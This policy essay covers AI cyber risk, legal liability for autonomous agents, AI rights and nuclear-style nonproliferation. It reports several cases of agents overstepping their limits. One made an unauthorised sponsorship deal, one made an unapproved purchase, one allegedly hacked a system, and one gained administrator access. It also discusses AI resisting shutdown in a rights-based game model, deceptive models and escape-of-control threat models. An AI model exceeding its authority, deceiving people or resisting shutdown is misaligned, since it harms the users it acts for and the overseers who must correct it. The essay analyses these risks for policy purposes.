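The May essay was a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) praises the original essay as among the best writing on AI and finds that the economic evidence so far fits it, but he is more worried about safety. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, he argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because it acquires dangerous abilities that even its developers did not foresee, and that this justifies "extraordinary" rules to keep some products off the market.

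Thompson did not define "extraordinary", so Narayanan and Kapoor propose three signs that an intervention is extraordinary. It restricts people because of harm that is anticipated but not yet demonstrated, which is harder to defend if a milder remedy exists. It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a developer whose model a criminal misuses. It bypasses ordinary lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration. An intervention need not have all three, but each one means it needs stronger justification. By this measure, Narayanan and Kapoor have little objection to voluntary testing before release and regard export controls on chips as a modest step. They object much more to licensing and to restrictions on open-weight models, which they think would gain a few months at most.

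Their own proposals have some of these marks too. If Congress required DNA suppliers to screen every order, the law would have two of the three, because it would rest on anticipated harm and burden companies that had harmed nobody. Its real advantage is that it would inconvenience only a few suppliers and leave everyone else free to use AI. The mark about responsibility also assumes that the danger comes from misuse. If a model escaped from its developer's laboratory, the developer would be directly responsible, so a rule aimed at the developer would no longer have that mark.

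Narayanan and Kapoor also make a concession that is a bigger problem for their argument. They expect AI to change the economy slowly, but they accept that an attacker does not have to wait for a large organisation to rearrange its work, whereas a hospital does. Their theory therefore implies that attackers will take up AI quickly and the weakest defenders slowly. They agree that resilience requires public investment.

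Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why governments have invested so little in resilience. To build it, legislators have to provide money, agencies have to cooperate and many local bodies have to act on what they are told. Narayanan and Kapoor think the US federal government is bad at this after decades of accumulating procedures and opportunities for veto. Restricting a few AI companies is easier, because the president can do much of it alone. It is also morally satisfying, since the burden falls on the companies that create the risk. This explanation is convincing, but it weakens their case for resilience, because a cruder policy that the government can carry out may protect people more than a better one that it cannot.

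### What governments had done by late 2026

As of May, Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no concrete federal action even on auditing and transparency, which both camps support. One of the few efforts they could cite was a letter from members of Congress asking for better coordination on cyber risks. In November, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*, based on conversations with more than 50 leaders in government, business and AI, that the White House and Congress had concentrated on safety regulation and data centres until that month. The White House's AI task force was now assessing near-daily reports of possible breaches, and the government had too few people with the right expertise. President Trump had just replaced his national cyber director with Kirsten Davies, previously the Pentagon's chief information officer, who knows the subject better than her predecessor.

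Meanwhile, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States faster than anyone can guard against the risks. Private donors have promised large sums for resilience. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind the maker of ChatGPT, has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience, although the figure may cover other purposes too. Donors can fund better defences but cannot require infrastructure operators, such as water companies, to adopt them.

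### Did defenders or attackers gain?

The cyber-capable models of 2026 tested the theory. In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its Mythos Preview model to search their own software for flaws. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June. The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks the change is general, and in *AI Vulnerability Finding* (2026) he endorsed a social media post estimating that 3 per cent of all critical software bugs ever recorded had come to light in the previous month.

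Repairs have not kept up with discoveries. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it has found in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in the ledger on 2 November, with only 217 marked as fixed. Over the previous eight weeks, the ledger had gained almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports. They judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and the other six were of low severity.

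VulnCheck is a security company and a persistent critic of Glasswing, and its count leaves out a lot. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. The ledger may also miss some open-source repairs. Still, the gap is too large to dismiss, and it fits the view of experts quoted by Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that repair is now the bottleneck.

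AI can also write patches, but less well. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two frontier models to repair six serious and complicated vulnerabilities. The models seldom closed every route of attack without changing how the program behaved. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying fault in place. The researchers chose hard cases, and developers have since released stronger models, so the results probably understate what AI can do now. They still explain why a surge in bug reports may not quickly make software much safer.

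Attackers seem to have gained less so far. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and knows of only two that anyone has exploited. Poireault's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026) reported a similar rate in July for AI-discovered flaws in general. But these figures are weak evidence about flaws that criminals find with AI, because criminals do not publish them. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes an attacker with a zero-day exploit, which targets a flaw unknown to the software's developer. Google believes AI helped to create the exploit, and this is the first such case it knows of. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering it first.

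In November, Google discovered an AI framework that turned security patches into working attacks without human help, according to Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*. Publishing a patch increases the risk to users who install it late, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the weakness. Suppose a hospital takes 30 days to install a patch and attackers need 20 days to build an attack from it, so the hospital is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' work to one day, the exposure rises to 29 days, even though the hospital is no slower.

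Hurried repairs also cause damage. VandeHei and Allen report that disruptions in November, including a Microsoft outage and a halt to American air travel, seem to have come mostly from attempts to secure systems against future attacks. The people they spoke to expected frequent and disruptive cyberattacks over the next 18 months. The investment firm Bridgewater was managing its money on the assumption of a one-in-three chance of an economically destabilising attack within a year. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted a rough transition and named hospitals and small agencies as the weak points. They may well be right that defenders will have the advantage in the long run. deSouza, who runs Google's security business, also expects code to end up harder to attack than ever after a dangerous transition, in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities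 Faster Than Ever* (2026). But that does little for a hospital that cannot install its patches today, and restricting access to the strongest models for a few months would be worth more if governments used the time to help it.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Resilience depends on enough surviving to recover. A hospital can restore its records from a backup, but a vaccine cannot help people whom an engineered virus has already killed, and humanity cannot recover from extinction. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several parts of the normal technology thesis on related grounds, arguing that policymakers should not set risks aside as speculative or delay preparing for a danger because it is not immediate.

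Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" when its true level may be zero and further research could settle the matter. Early in 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment in the same category, and would respond with more research and monitoring before any drastic restriction. The analogy works only if the evidence arrives in time. Astronomers had seven years and could track the asteroid directly, but a deceptive model might look safe until it was too late to act.

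Their stronger reply is that the same downstream defences protect against both criminals and misaligned AI. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed to its investors support this. Proper password security would have stopped the model that gained administrator access, just as it would have stopped a thief. Similarly, a DNA supplier can refuse a dangerous order whoever places it. So resilience, as Narayanan and Kapoor use the word, includes a good deal of prevention.

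These defences would have to hold against a system that could look for weaknesses in all of them at once, perhaps better than the people who maintain them. Narayanan and Kapoor think the defences can hold, because they expect external limits to bind even a self-improving system. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they accept that parts of their framework may eventually need revision, but they think that point is too far off for policymakers to usefully prepare for now. Someone who expects self-improving AI within a few years cannot accept this delay, because people might no longer be able to revise the framework by the time it needed revision.

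## Who answers for an AI that acts on its own?

Good password security keeps out both thieves and stray AI agents, so a hospital can protect itself without knowing which of them tried to get in. But someone who has lost money needs to know who or what caused the loss, because they have to claim the money from somebody. That is difficult when no human chose the act.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, cites an example from the *New York Times*. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent made a deal with a Swiss businessman that committed Heyneman to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (roughly $31,000). Heyneman said he couldn't pay. The organisers threatened to bar him from the event, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

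### Two meanings of "agent"

Heyneman's agent was an economic actor, and the dispute was over a bill. An AI that might become humanity's successor raises the much larger question of whether anyone should build it. Policy writers often start with disputes like Heyneman's and drift towards this larger question.

Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, deals mostly with modest mistakes, such as OpenAI's agent Operator spending $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without his permission. A footnote adds a different kind of risk, in which "highly competent agents pursue goals misaligned with human values", but Haykel leaves catastrophes to other writers. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, ranges from accidents with driverless cars to the fear that humanity is "creating successors rather than servants".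 The range is deliberate, because he is writing for a book on superintelligence, but his list of options for lawmakers mixes remedies for accidents with measures against being replaced. One option would let AI systems act for people without becoming legal persons, which helps to settle who pays when something goes wrong. Another would make it a crime to create self-aware or self-replicating machines.

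The drift is harder to spot in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), which argues that rules for holding humans accountable "will fail once AIs can operate without human oversight". This refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems at least as capable as people, which might resist being shut down. But Heyneman's agent already worked without oversight while he slept. He could presumably have turned it off when he woke, and the organisers knew whom to bill. A person can answer for an agent they chose not to watch, but it is much harder to hold anyone responsible for a system that nobody can stop. Using the same phrase for both makes a shopping assistant look like evidence that such a system is coming.

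### The bill from Davos

Software can make a contract without being a legal person. Chesterman points to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an American model statute that validates deals made by electronic agents for their users. Whether Heyneman had to honour this deal would depend on his agent's authority. The law firm FKKS expects courts to turn to agency law, the rules for people who act on someone else's behalf.

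Actual authority comes from what the user has told the agent to do, through instructions or settings, or has repeatedly let it do. A request for meetings hardly covers a $31,000 sponsorship. Apparent authority protects an outsider who reasonably relied on the user's own conduct. The businessman could argue that Heyneman made the agent look authorised by sending it to negotiate in his name. Heyneman would also owe the money if he had ratified the deal, for instance by knowingly accepting a sponsor's benefits, but he refused to pay as soon as he found out.

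If he wins that argument, the businessman bears the loss. A human agent who exceeds their authority usually has to compensate the other party, but software has no money, so the businessman would have to seek compensation from whoever built or supplied it.

The rules differ when an agent commits a wrong against an outsider. Suppose the agent had hacked the forum's registration system, as an Australian user's agent allegedly hacked a gym's. Employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This covers minor detours from the job, but usually not a "frolic", a serious departure for the employee's own purposes. Clients who hire an independent contractor are generally not liable for how the contractor does the work. Yao thinks a user who sets a goal and leaves the method to an agent resembles such a client, and would place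 responsibility on the companies that let the agent act without limits.

The comparison between an AI and an independent contractor has limits. Yao also applies it to the Davos bill, but that bill is a matter of contract, and an independent contractor can have authority to sign contracts. The client of a human contractor also escapes liability partly because the victim can sue the contractor instead.

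Heyneman might instead claim that the product was defective, since a spending cap or a request for confirmation would have made it safer at little cost. But under the economic loss rule, most American courts refuse product liability claims for purely financial losses. He might do better with a claim for breach of contract or deceptive marketing, depending on the terms he accepted. If a travel company had supplied the agent to its customers, he could also sue that company for negligence. FKKS expects courts to examine how carefully a deployer chose its vendor, tested the agent and supervised it.

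### What the chatbot ruling settled

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal has already decided a negligence claim of this kind, for a much smaller sum, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. Its answer was that customers could claim the discount up to 90 days after buying a ticket, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt paid full fare, and the airline refused the refund.

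Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. He awarded damages of C$650.88, plus interest and fees.

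The ruling settles less about autonomy than its fame suggests. Companies usually answer for what their human representatives tell customers, so Air Canada would probably have lost even if Rivers had treated the chatbot as its agent. Rivers also based his decision on the airline's carelessness, so a company that had properly tested its chatbot might have won. Other courts need not follow a small-claims tribunal, especially when the airline gave it no information about how the chatbot worked. Sookman (2024), in a commentary titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools, which seems right.

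California has since barred the bolder version of the airline's argument. Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law is about autonomy, but its author described it as a guardrail for "AI products" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025). Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability, and may blame someone else. A developer can therefore argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, which in practice may come close to the barred defense.

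A user's permission may not be enough to make an agent's actions lawful. In March 2026 a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, whose shopping agent Comet logged into customers' Amazon accounts at their request. The judge found that Comet probably broke computer crime law because it had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. Perplexity appealed. FKKS warns that if Amazon wins the appeal, platforms could veto the tools that people use on their own accounts.

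### Dividing the responsibility

A careless user may recover nothing even when the developer is also at fault. Haykel sorts American states by how they treat a victim who is partly to blame. Applied to a $10,000 loss, the rules give the following results (South Dakota has its own rule).

| Rule | Where it applies | User 20% at fault | User 50% at fault | User 60% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any fault bars the claim | 4 states and Washington, DC | $0 | $0 | $0 |
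| The award shrinks with fault | 12 states | $8,000 | $5,000 | $4,000 |
| The same, but nothing from 50% | 10 states | $8,000 | $0 | $0 |
| The same, but nothing from 51% | 23 states | $8,000 | $5,000 | $0 |

A journalist lost $31.43 after logging Operator, an AI agent, into his grocery account. In Virginia, where a plaintiff's own negligence can bar recovery, giving the agent that access might have barred his entire claim. Haykel suggests that when an agent departs from published good practice, courts should presume the developer liable unless the developer proves otherwise.

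The think tank Interface, in *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), would divide responsibility by how much control the user has, an idea it borrows from British law on self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in charge of a car that is driving itself is not criminally liable for how it drives, and the company behind the system answers instead. Under an earlier Act, insurers pay the victims and can recover the money from the manufacturer. Interface proposes five levels for AI agents. At the lowest, an agent does narrow tasks under close supervision and the user remains largely responsible. At level 5, it decides when and how to act with hardly any human involvement, so most responsibility moves to developers, possibly under strict liability.

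Applied mechanically, this would reward Heyneman for giving his agent as much freedom as possible. Interface recognises the problem and would still require users to choose and supervise their agents carefully. The levels are also hard to measure, because the same agent may ask for approval at every step under one setting and never under another.

In Britain, regulators must also authorise self-driving cars before companies put them on the road, and Interface asks whether level 5 agents should similarly "need authorisation for use in certain high-risk (or open ended) contexts". This authorisation would be a licence, but agents would need it for the same reason that cars and pacemakers need approval, not because an agent might replace anyone.

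Yao would classify the harmful step instead of the whole system. A court would check the agent's log for the user's goal and a chain of steps from that goal to the harm. It would also check whether the agent had permission for the step and whether it made a serious commitment without asking. The Davos sponsorship counts as a failed collaboration, because it was an unauthorised means to something Heyneman wanted. If an agent adopts a new goal that the user never saw, Yao calls it "drift", treats it like an employee's frolic and makes the developer strictly liable. Where the user controls every step, the AI is a mere tool and ordinary product law applies.

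To meet Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard, developers would have to build agents that ask for confirmation before serious commitments, flag uncertainty in their advice, regularly check their actions against the user's goal, and keep tamper-evident logs. A court could hold missing logs against whoever controlled them. The scheme suits disputes over purchases well, since the evidence is mostly digital. But no court has tried it, and Yao accepts that people may get used to confirmation requests and approve them without thinking. A Californian user who pleaded that an agent was on a frolic of its own would also come close to raising the defence the state has just abolished.

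Other proposals rely less on finding fault. The RISE Act, a federal bill from 2025, would protect developers from liability for errors when licensed professionals use their systems, provided the developers publish detailed documentation. Under SB 813, a Californian bill, private bodies would audit developers, and those certified would have a defence against some injury claims. Haykel worries that auditors would compete for clients by being lenient. Operator bought the eggs despite OpenAI's safeguards against unauthorised purchases, which is a reason to doubt that anyone can yet certify such safeguards. Haykel prefers narrower protections, such as one that covers a developer only against claims from customers who chose to use the agent, so that bystanders could still sue.

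A no-fault fund would compensate victims without establishing blame, as the American vaccine injury programme has done since the 1980s, at a cost of more than $4 billion. This has appeal for small purchases, because few people will sue over $31.43, and Haykel suggests a pilot scheme for unauthorised transactions by financial agents. A fund would need better data on how often agents fail, and it could make developers careless unless it recovered its payments from those at fault, as the American oil spill fund does.

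A victim who wants to sue first has to find out whose agent it was. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an AI agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. He learned more when its operator came forward, but he could not have counted on that. Interface wants labels that show when people are dealing with an agent, identifiers that link each agent to someone responsible, and possibly a public register. Officials could record who is responsible for an agent without requiring a licence to operate it. Insurance would then ensure that the person on the register could pay damages, and Yao suggests lower premiums for agents with better safeguards.

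### Could the AI answer for itself?

Companies own property, sign contracts and pay damages, even though they are not human. In 2017 the European Parliament urged the European Commission to consider a legal status for robots, under which the most advanced might become "electronic persons" responsible for damage they cause. The Commission never proposed one, and in 2020 the Parliament itself took the view that AI systems have no legal personality.

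Chesterman objects that firms would use legal personhood for AI to shed responsibility. If a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay, even though the car owns nothing. Supporters can reply that lawmakers could make the manufacturer fund or insure the new person, and could let victims sue the manufacturer too. Some scholars cite the *peculium* of Roman law, a fund with which a slave could do business without being a legal person. These replies answer the objection, but they also make personhood look unnecessary. If the money comes from the manufacturer or its insurer, the victim gains little from an extra defendant. Chesterman would rather strengthen existing law, with traceable code, strict duties of oversight and financial security for potential harm.

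Salib and Goldstein want rights for AI for another reason. They think people would be safer if AGI could make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. A developer has good reason to shut down or retrain a system whose goals differ from its own, and the system has good reason to resist. In their illustrative model, each side gets 3,000 points if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither attacked than if both did.

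A treaty wouldn't help, because nobody would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Small trades might help. For example, people could offer an AI computing power in return for a cure for a deadly cancer. If each trade earns each side 3 points, then after 1,667 trades each side has more than the 5,000 points it could have won by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the lower value of later gains, and write that it would in general just mean more trades. That understates the problem. If each trade is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, even a 0.1 per cent daily chance that trading will end caps the value of the series at 3,000, which makes attacking the better choice. The numbers are arbitrary, but there is a ceiling whatever they are. Mutual attack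 also remains stable, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking.

People must also continue to have something to offer the AI. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage for this. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour should pay an accountant $300 to do her taxes even if she could do them in half an hour, because her half-hour is worth $500. In the same way, an AI might hire people to maintain its servers while it did something more valuable. They admit this could fail, for instance if AIs ran short of the energy that humans need to survive, or became so powerful that they would lose almost nothing by attacking.

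Rights would also let the state enforce laws against AI systems directly. Further punishment would do little to deter a system that already expects its owner to shut it down, but the state could threaten to take property from a system that owns some. Salib and Goldstein suggest forbidding AIs to invest in weapons or to improve their own capabilities without human oversight, and requiring them to disclose how they use computing power. Chesterman describes an approach that wouldn't require rights, in which developers build legal norms into a system's design.

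Salib and Goldstein accept that wealth could turn a moderately powerful AI into an unbeatable one. They think the risk is worth taking because, in their model, conflict is almost certain if AIs have no rights. Anyone who doubts that premise has much less reason to agree. By their own account, rights would also make little difference to systems that people can easily control, such as agents that book trips and buy eggs.

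Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, animals and inanimate objects. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also declare AI systems nonsentient, bar them from owning property or running companies, and hold their owners or developers responsible for harm. Only the provision on responsibility would help a victim. Denying personhood stops companies from arguing that the AI itself is liable, but it doesn't settle whether the user, the deployer or the developer should pay.

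For an agent that may spend money badly or break into a booking system, it is enough that victims can trace the act to someone able to pay compensation. This is compatible with treating the agent as a product, since a missing spending cap is a design flaw as well as a lapse in supervision. These risks don't justify banning the agent, just as dishonest brokers don't justify banning brokers. An argument for a ban must also claim that a system might escape the control of everyone a court could hold responsible.

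## Why does the successor framing lead to nonproliferation?

If an AI system escaped the control of everyone who could be held responsible for it, a court could do nothing useful afterwards. Governments would have to prevent the escape, and one way is to limit how many organisations can build such a system. Policymakers call this nonproliferation, a term borrowed from efforts to limit the number of countries with nuclear weapons.

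### The argument for fewer developers

The argument starts from the claim that a sufficiently capable AI could escape human control. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call this the default outcome if companies build superintelligence soon, because nobody has a robust way to steer such a system. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt AI development.

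The argument also depends on the claim that if an AI escaped human control anywhere, the harm could be irreversible for everyone. A careful country would then still be at risk from a careless one, and each additional developer would add another chance of disaster. If each developer independently has a 5 per cent chance of losing control, the chance that at least one of *n* developers does so is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 5 per cent for one developer, 23 per cent for five and 64 per cent for twenty. Advocates must also assume, though they don't always say so, that governments can limit the number of developers without doing more harm than they prevent.

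Those percentages assume that each developer succeeds or fails independently. But developers use similar methods, so if the methods fail for one, they may fail for all. In the extreme case where everyone succeeds or fails together, twenty developers are no riskier than one. The number of developers would then matter mainly because competition leaves each one less time for safety work.

A bigger difficulty is that cutting the number of developers to one still leaves a 5 per cent risk. Barnett and Scher compare several possible futures and rate a single American national project as low risk for misuse but high risk for loss of control. They prefer a worldwide halt. Anyone who shares their view of the danger has reason to want no developers at all, so nonproliferation suits people who think a careful few could succeed, or who see it as a step towards a halt.

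Much of the argument still applies if the threat is a terrorist using an obedient model to design a pathogen, rather than an AI that escapes. The harm could still be irreversible, and wider access would still increase the risk, but the argument no longer depends on the belief that AI could become superhuman or act against its makers. The risk of losing control depends on who can build and run the most capable systems, while the risk of misuse depends on everyone who can use them, including customers. A company that guards its model's parameters and screens its customers has therefore dealt with much of the misuse problem, but has done little to prevent an AI from escaping the company's own laboratory.

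The value of delay differs too. If criminals get a capability six months later, hospitals can use the time to install patches. Delaying an uncontrollable system by six months helps only if people use the time to learn how to control it or agree not to build it.

### How countries limit nuclear weapons

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, is a bargain. Five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them, but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire any, and in return the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology.

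The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that members without weapons keep their promise. These members declare their nuclear material, and inspectors verify the declarations and use cameras and seals to monitor the material between visits. Much of this work is bookkeeping. A plant that starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 35 should have 105. If inspectors measure only 96, then 9 kilograms are missing, and the IAEA treats 8 as roughly enough for a bomb. At a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year, though, a measurement error of 0.1 per cent could hide a bomb's worth. Inspectors can also miss undeclared material. In the 1980s, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while the IAEA inspected its declared sites.

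Supplier countries add export controls on nuclear material and equipment. They began coordinating these controls more closely after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. If the IAEA finds a violation, it can report the country to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions. But the five countries that can veto sanctions are the same five that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many governments feared in the 1960s.

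Each part of this system has a proposed counterpart for AI.

| Nuclear system | Proposed counterpart for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The treaty's bargain | Countries give up building frontier models and get a share of the benefits | Countries that are behind may suspect a plan to keep them there |
| IAEA inspections | An international body inspects large data centres | Software is harder to inspect than metal, and private companies run most of the projects |
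| Accounting for fissile material | A register of advanced chips | Chips are not radioactive, so hidden ones are harder to find |
| Export controls | Limits on who can buy chips or obtain a model's parameters | Developers have published many of the methods |
| Enforcement | Sanctions, or sabotage of data centres | Governments disagree about the danger |

The accounting can reveal the theft of 8 kilograms of plutonium because the plant then has 8 kilograms less, but it can't reveal the copying of a model's parameters because the original stays where it was. A trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up a terabyte, which fits on a drive that a thief could carry in a pocket.

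### What researchers take from the nuclear case

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons in nuclear history. Many discuss an "IAEA for AI", and most of these stress the idea's limits, including the IAEA's own trouble with enforcement and how fast AI changes. Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even where the technologies differ, because it can help governments avoid plans that would fail.

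The Baruch Plan is one such warning. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, attribute the rejection to Soviet suspicion that the Americans wanted to cement their lead. They think the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both gained from stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The United States and China have not yet reached a similar understanding about AI.

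The philosopher Toby Ord draws another warning from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Soviet spies stole its secrets despite tight security at Los Alamos. Ord expects that key AI ideas would leak at a similar rate, so rivals would stay close behind the leader. This counts against the hope, shared by many supporters of nonproliferation, that a responsible leader could stop just before the dangerous point and use its head start to make the technology safe.

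Hatz makes a good case for studying the analogy. But most of these lessons are about what goes wrong, so they do little to show that a copy of the nuclear system would work.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) borrows from nuclear history more openly than most proposals. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper combines deterrence between great powers with nonproliferation and measures to make the United States more competitive.

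For deterrence, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang adapt mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would attack because both would be destroyed. They call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Their reasoning, as Delaney explains it in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, is that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival is about to build superintelligence alone, and will use force to stop it. These powers might launch cyberattacks on the rival's data centres, or even bomb the data centres and their power supply. A country that expects this has little to gain from racing. To reduce the danger of war, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside.

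The nonproliferation part concerns terrorists. Governments would track high-end chips, companies would protect their models' parameters from theft, and developers would build in safeguards against misuse. Someone who considers superintelligence a fantasy could accept all of these measures. The proposal that takes the nuclear template furthest therefore justifies nonproliferation mainly by the risk of misuse, and uses the fear of superintelligence to justify the threat of sabotage.

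The two parts also conflict. Barnett and Scher note that security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists, yet weak enough for foreign governments to watch and sabotage the work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes if projects became very hard to sabotage by other means. The paper still sees some merit in the idea, since mutual deterrence would slow both sides down instead of speeding them up as a race does, but it expects deterrence to delay progress rather than stop it permanently. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under such a system as high, which seems fair because the system relies on countries being willing to bomb each other's computing facilities.

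### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against nonproliferation

In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that nonproliferation is appealing, and possibly necessary, if one sees future AI as a superintelligence. If only a few actors have powerful AI, governments can watch them. Narayanan and Kapoor reject that view of AI and also think the policy would be impossible to enforce.

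Their reply to Derek Thompson, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, but it was at least somewhat enforceable because bombs depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no such bottleneck. The core techniques are well known, many organisations publish their code and training methods, and a state can easily afford to train a frontier model. As training gets cheaper, inspectors would also have to watch ever smaller data centres.

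Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the controls to keep growing. A government that starts by licensing frontier models might go on to ban open-weight releases and then restrict the movement of researchers. They recall that the United States once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

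They also think that successful nonproliferation would create new dangers. If only a few companies could build powerful models, thousands of applications would depend on the same ones, and an attacker who found a flaw in one model could exploit it everywhere. Computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in this way in the 2000s. Only the staff of those few companies would have the deep access that safety research requires. And if governments relied on scarcity for protection, that protection could disappear all at once if a model leaked or someone found a cheaper way to train one.

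The Windows comparison works well for ordinary flaws. If a worm disables one system, others keep running, so variety helps. The comparison works much less well for a failure that nobody survives, because a second, safer model is no use as a backup and each additional design is another chance for such a failure. Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for variety therefore depends on their view that society can recover.

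The danger of a single point of failure is a reason not to rely on nonproliferation alone. A government could restrict the riskiest models and also help hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that the restrictions would draw attention away from better defences. That is plausible, but they also say that governments neglect those defences anyway.

### Are chips the missing uranium?

Supporters of nonproliferation answer that chips are a physical bottleneck for AI. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that governments can control computing hardware because it is tangible and its supply chain is concentrated. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. Even a team that has read all the published research needs thousands of these chips to train a frontier model. Mauricio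 Baker, whom Hatz also reviews, thinks inspectors could make verification manageable by concentrating on chips.

This is a good answer to the claim that published knowledge is enough. It is weaker against copying, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge, because someone who downloads a finished model avoids the cost of training it. Makrehchi likewise notes that spreading a model costs little once its developers release the parameters. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that chip export controls can keep a dangerous capability out of public reach for more than a few months.

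### How long does a lead last?

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones gives a rough test of that estimate. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the lag at an average of three months in October 2025, using an index that combines many tests. It repeated the measurement in May 2026 and found an average of four months since January. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, looked only at cyber abilities and found a longer lag, as did Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

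| Measured by | Date | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

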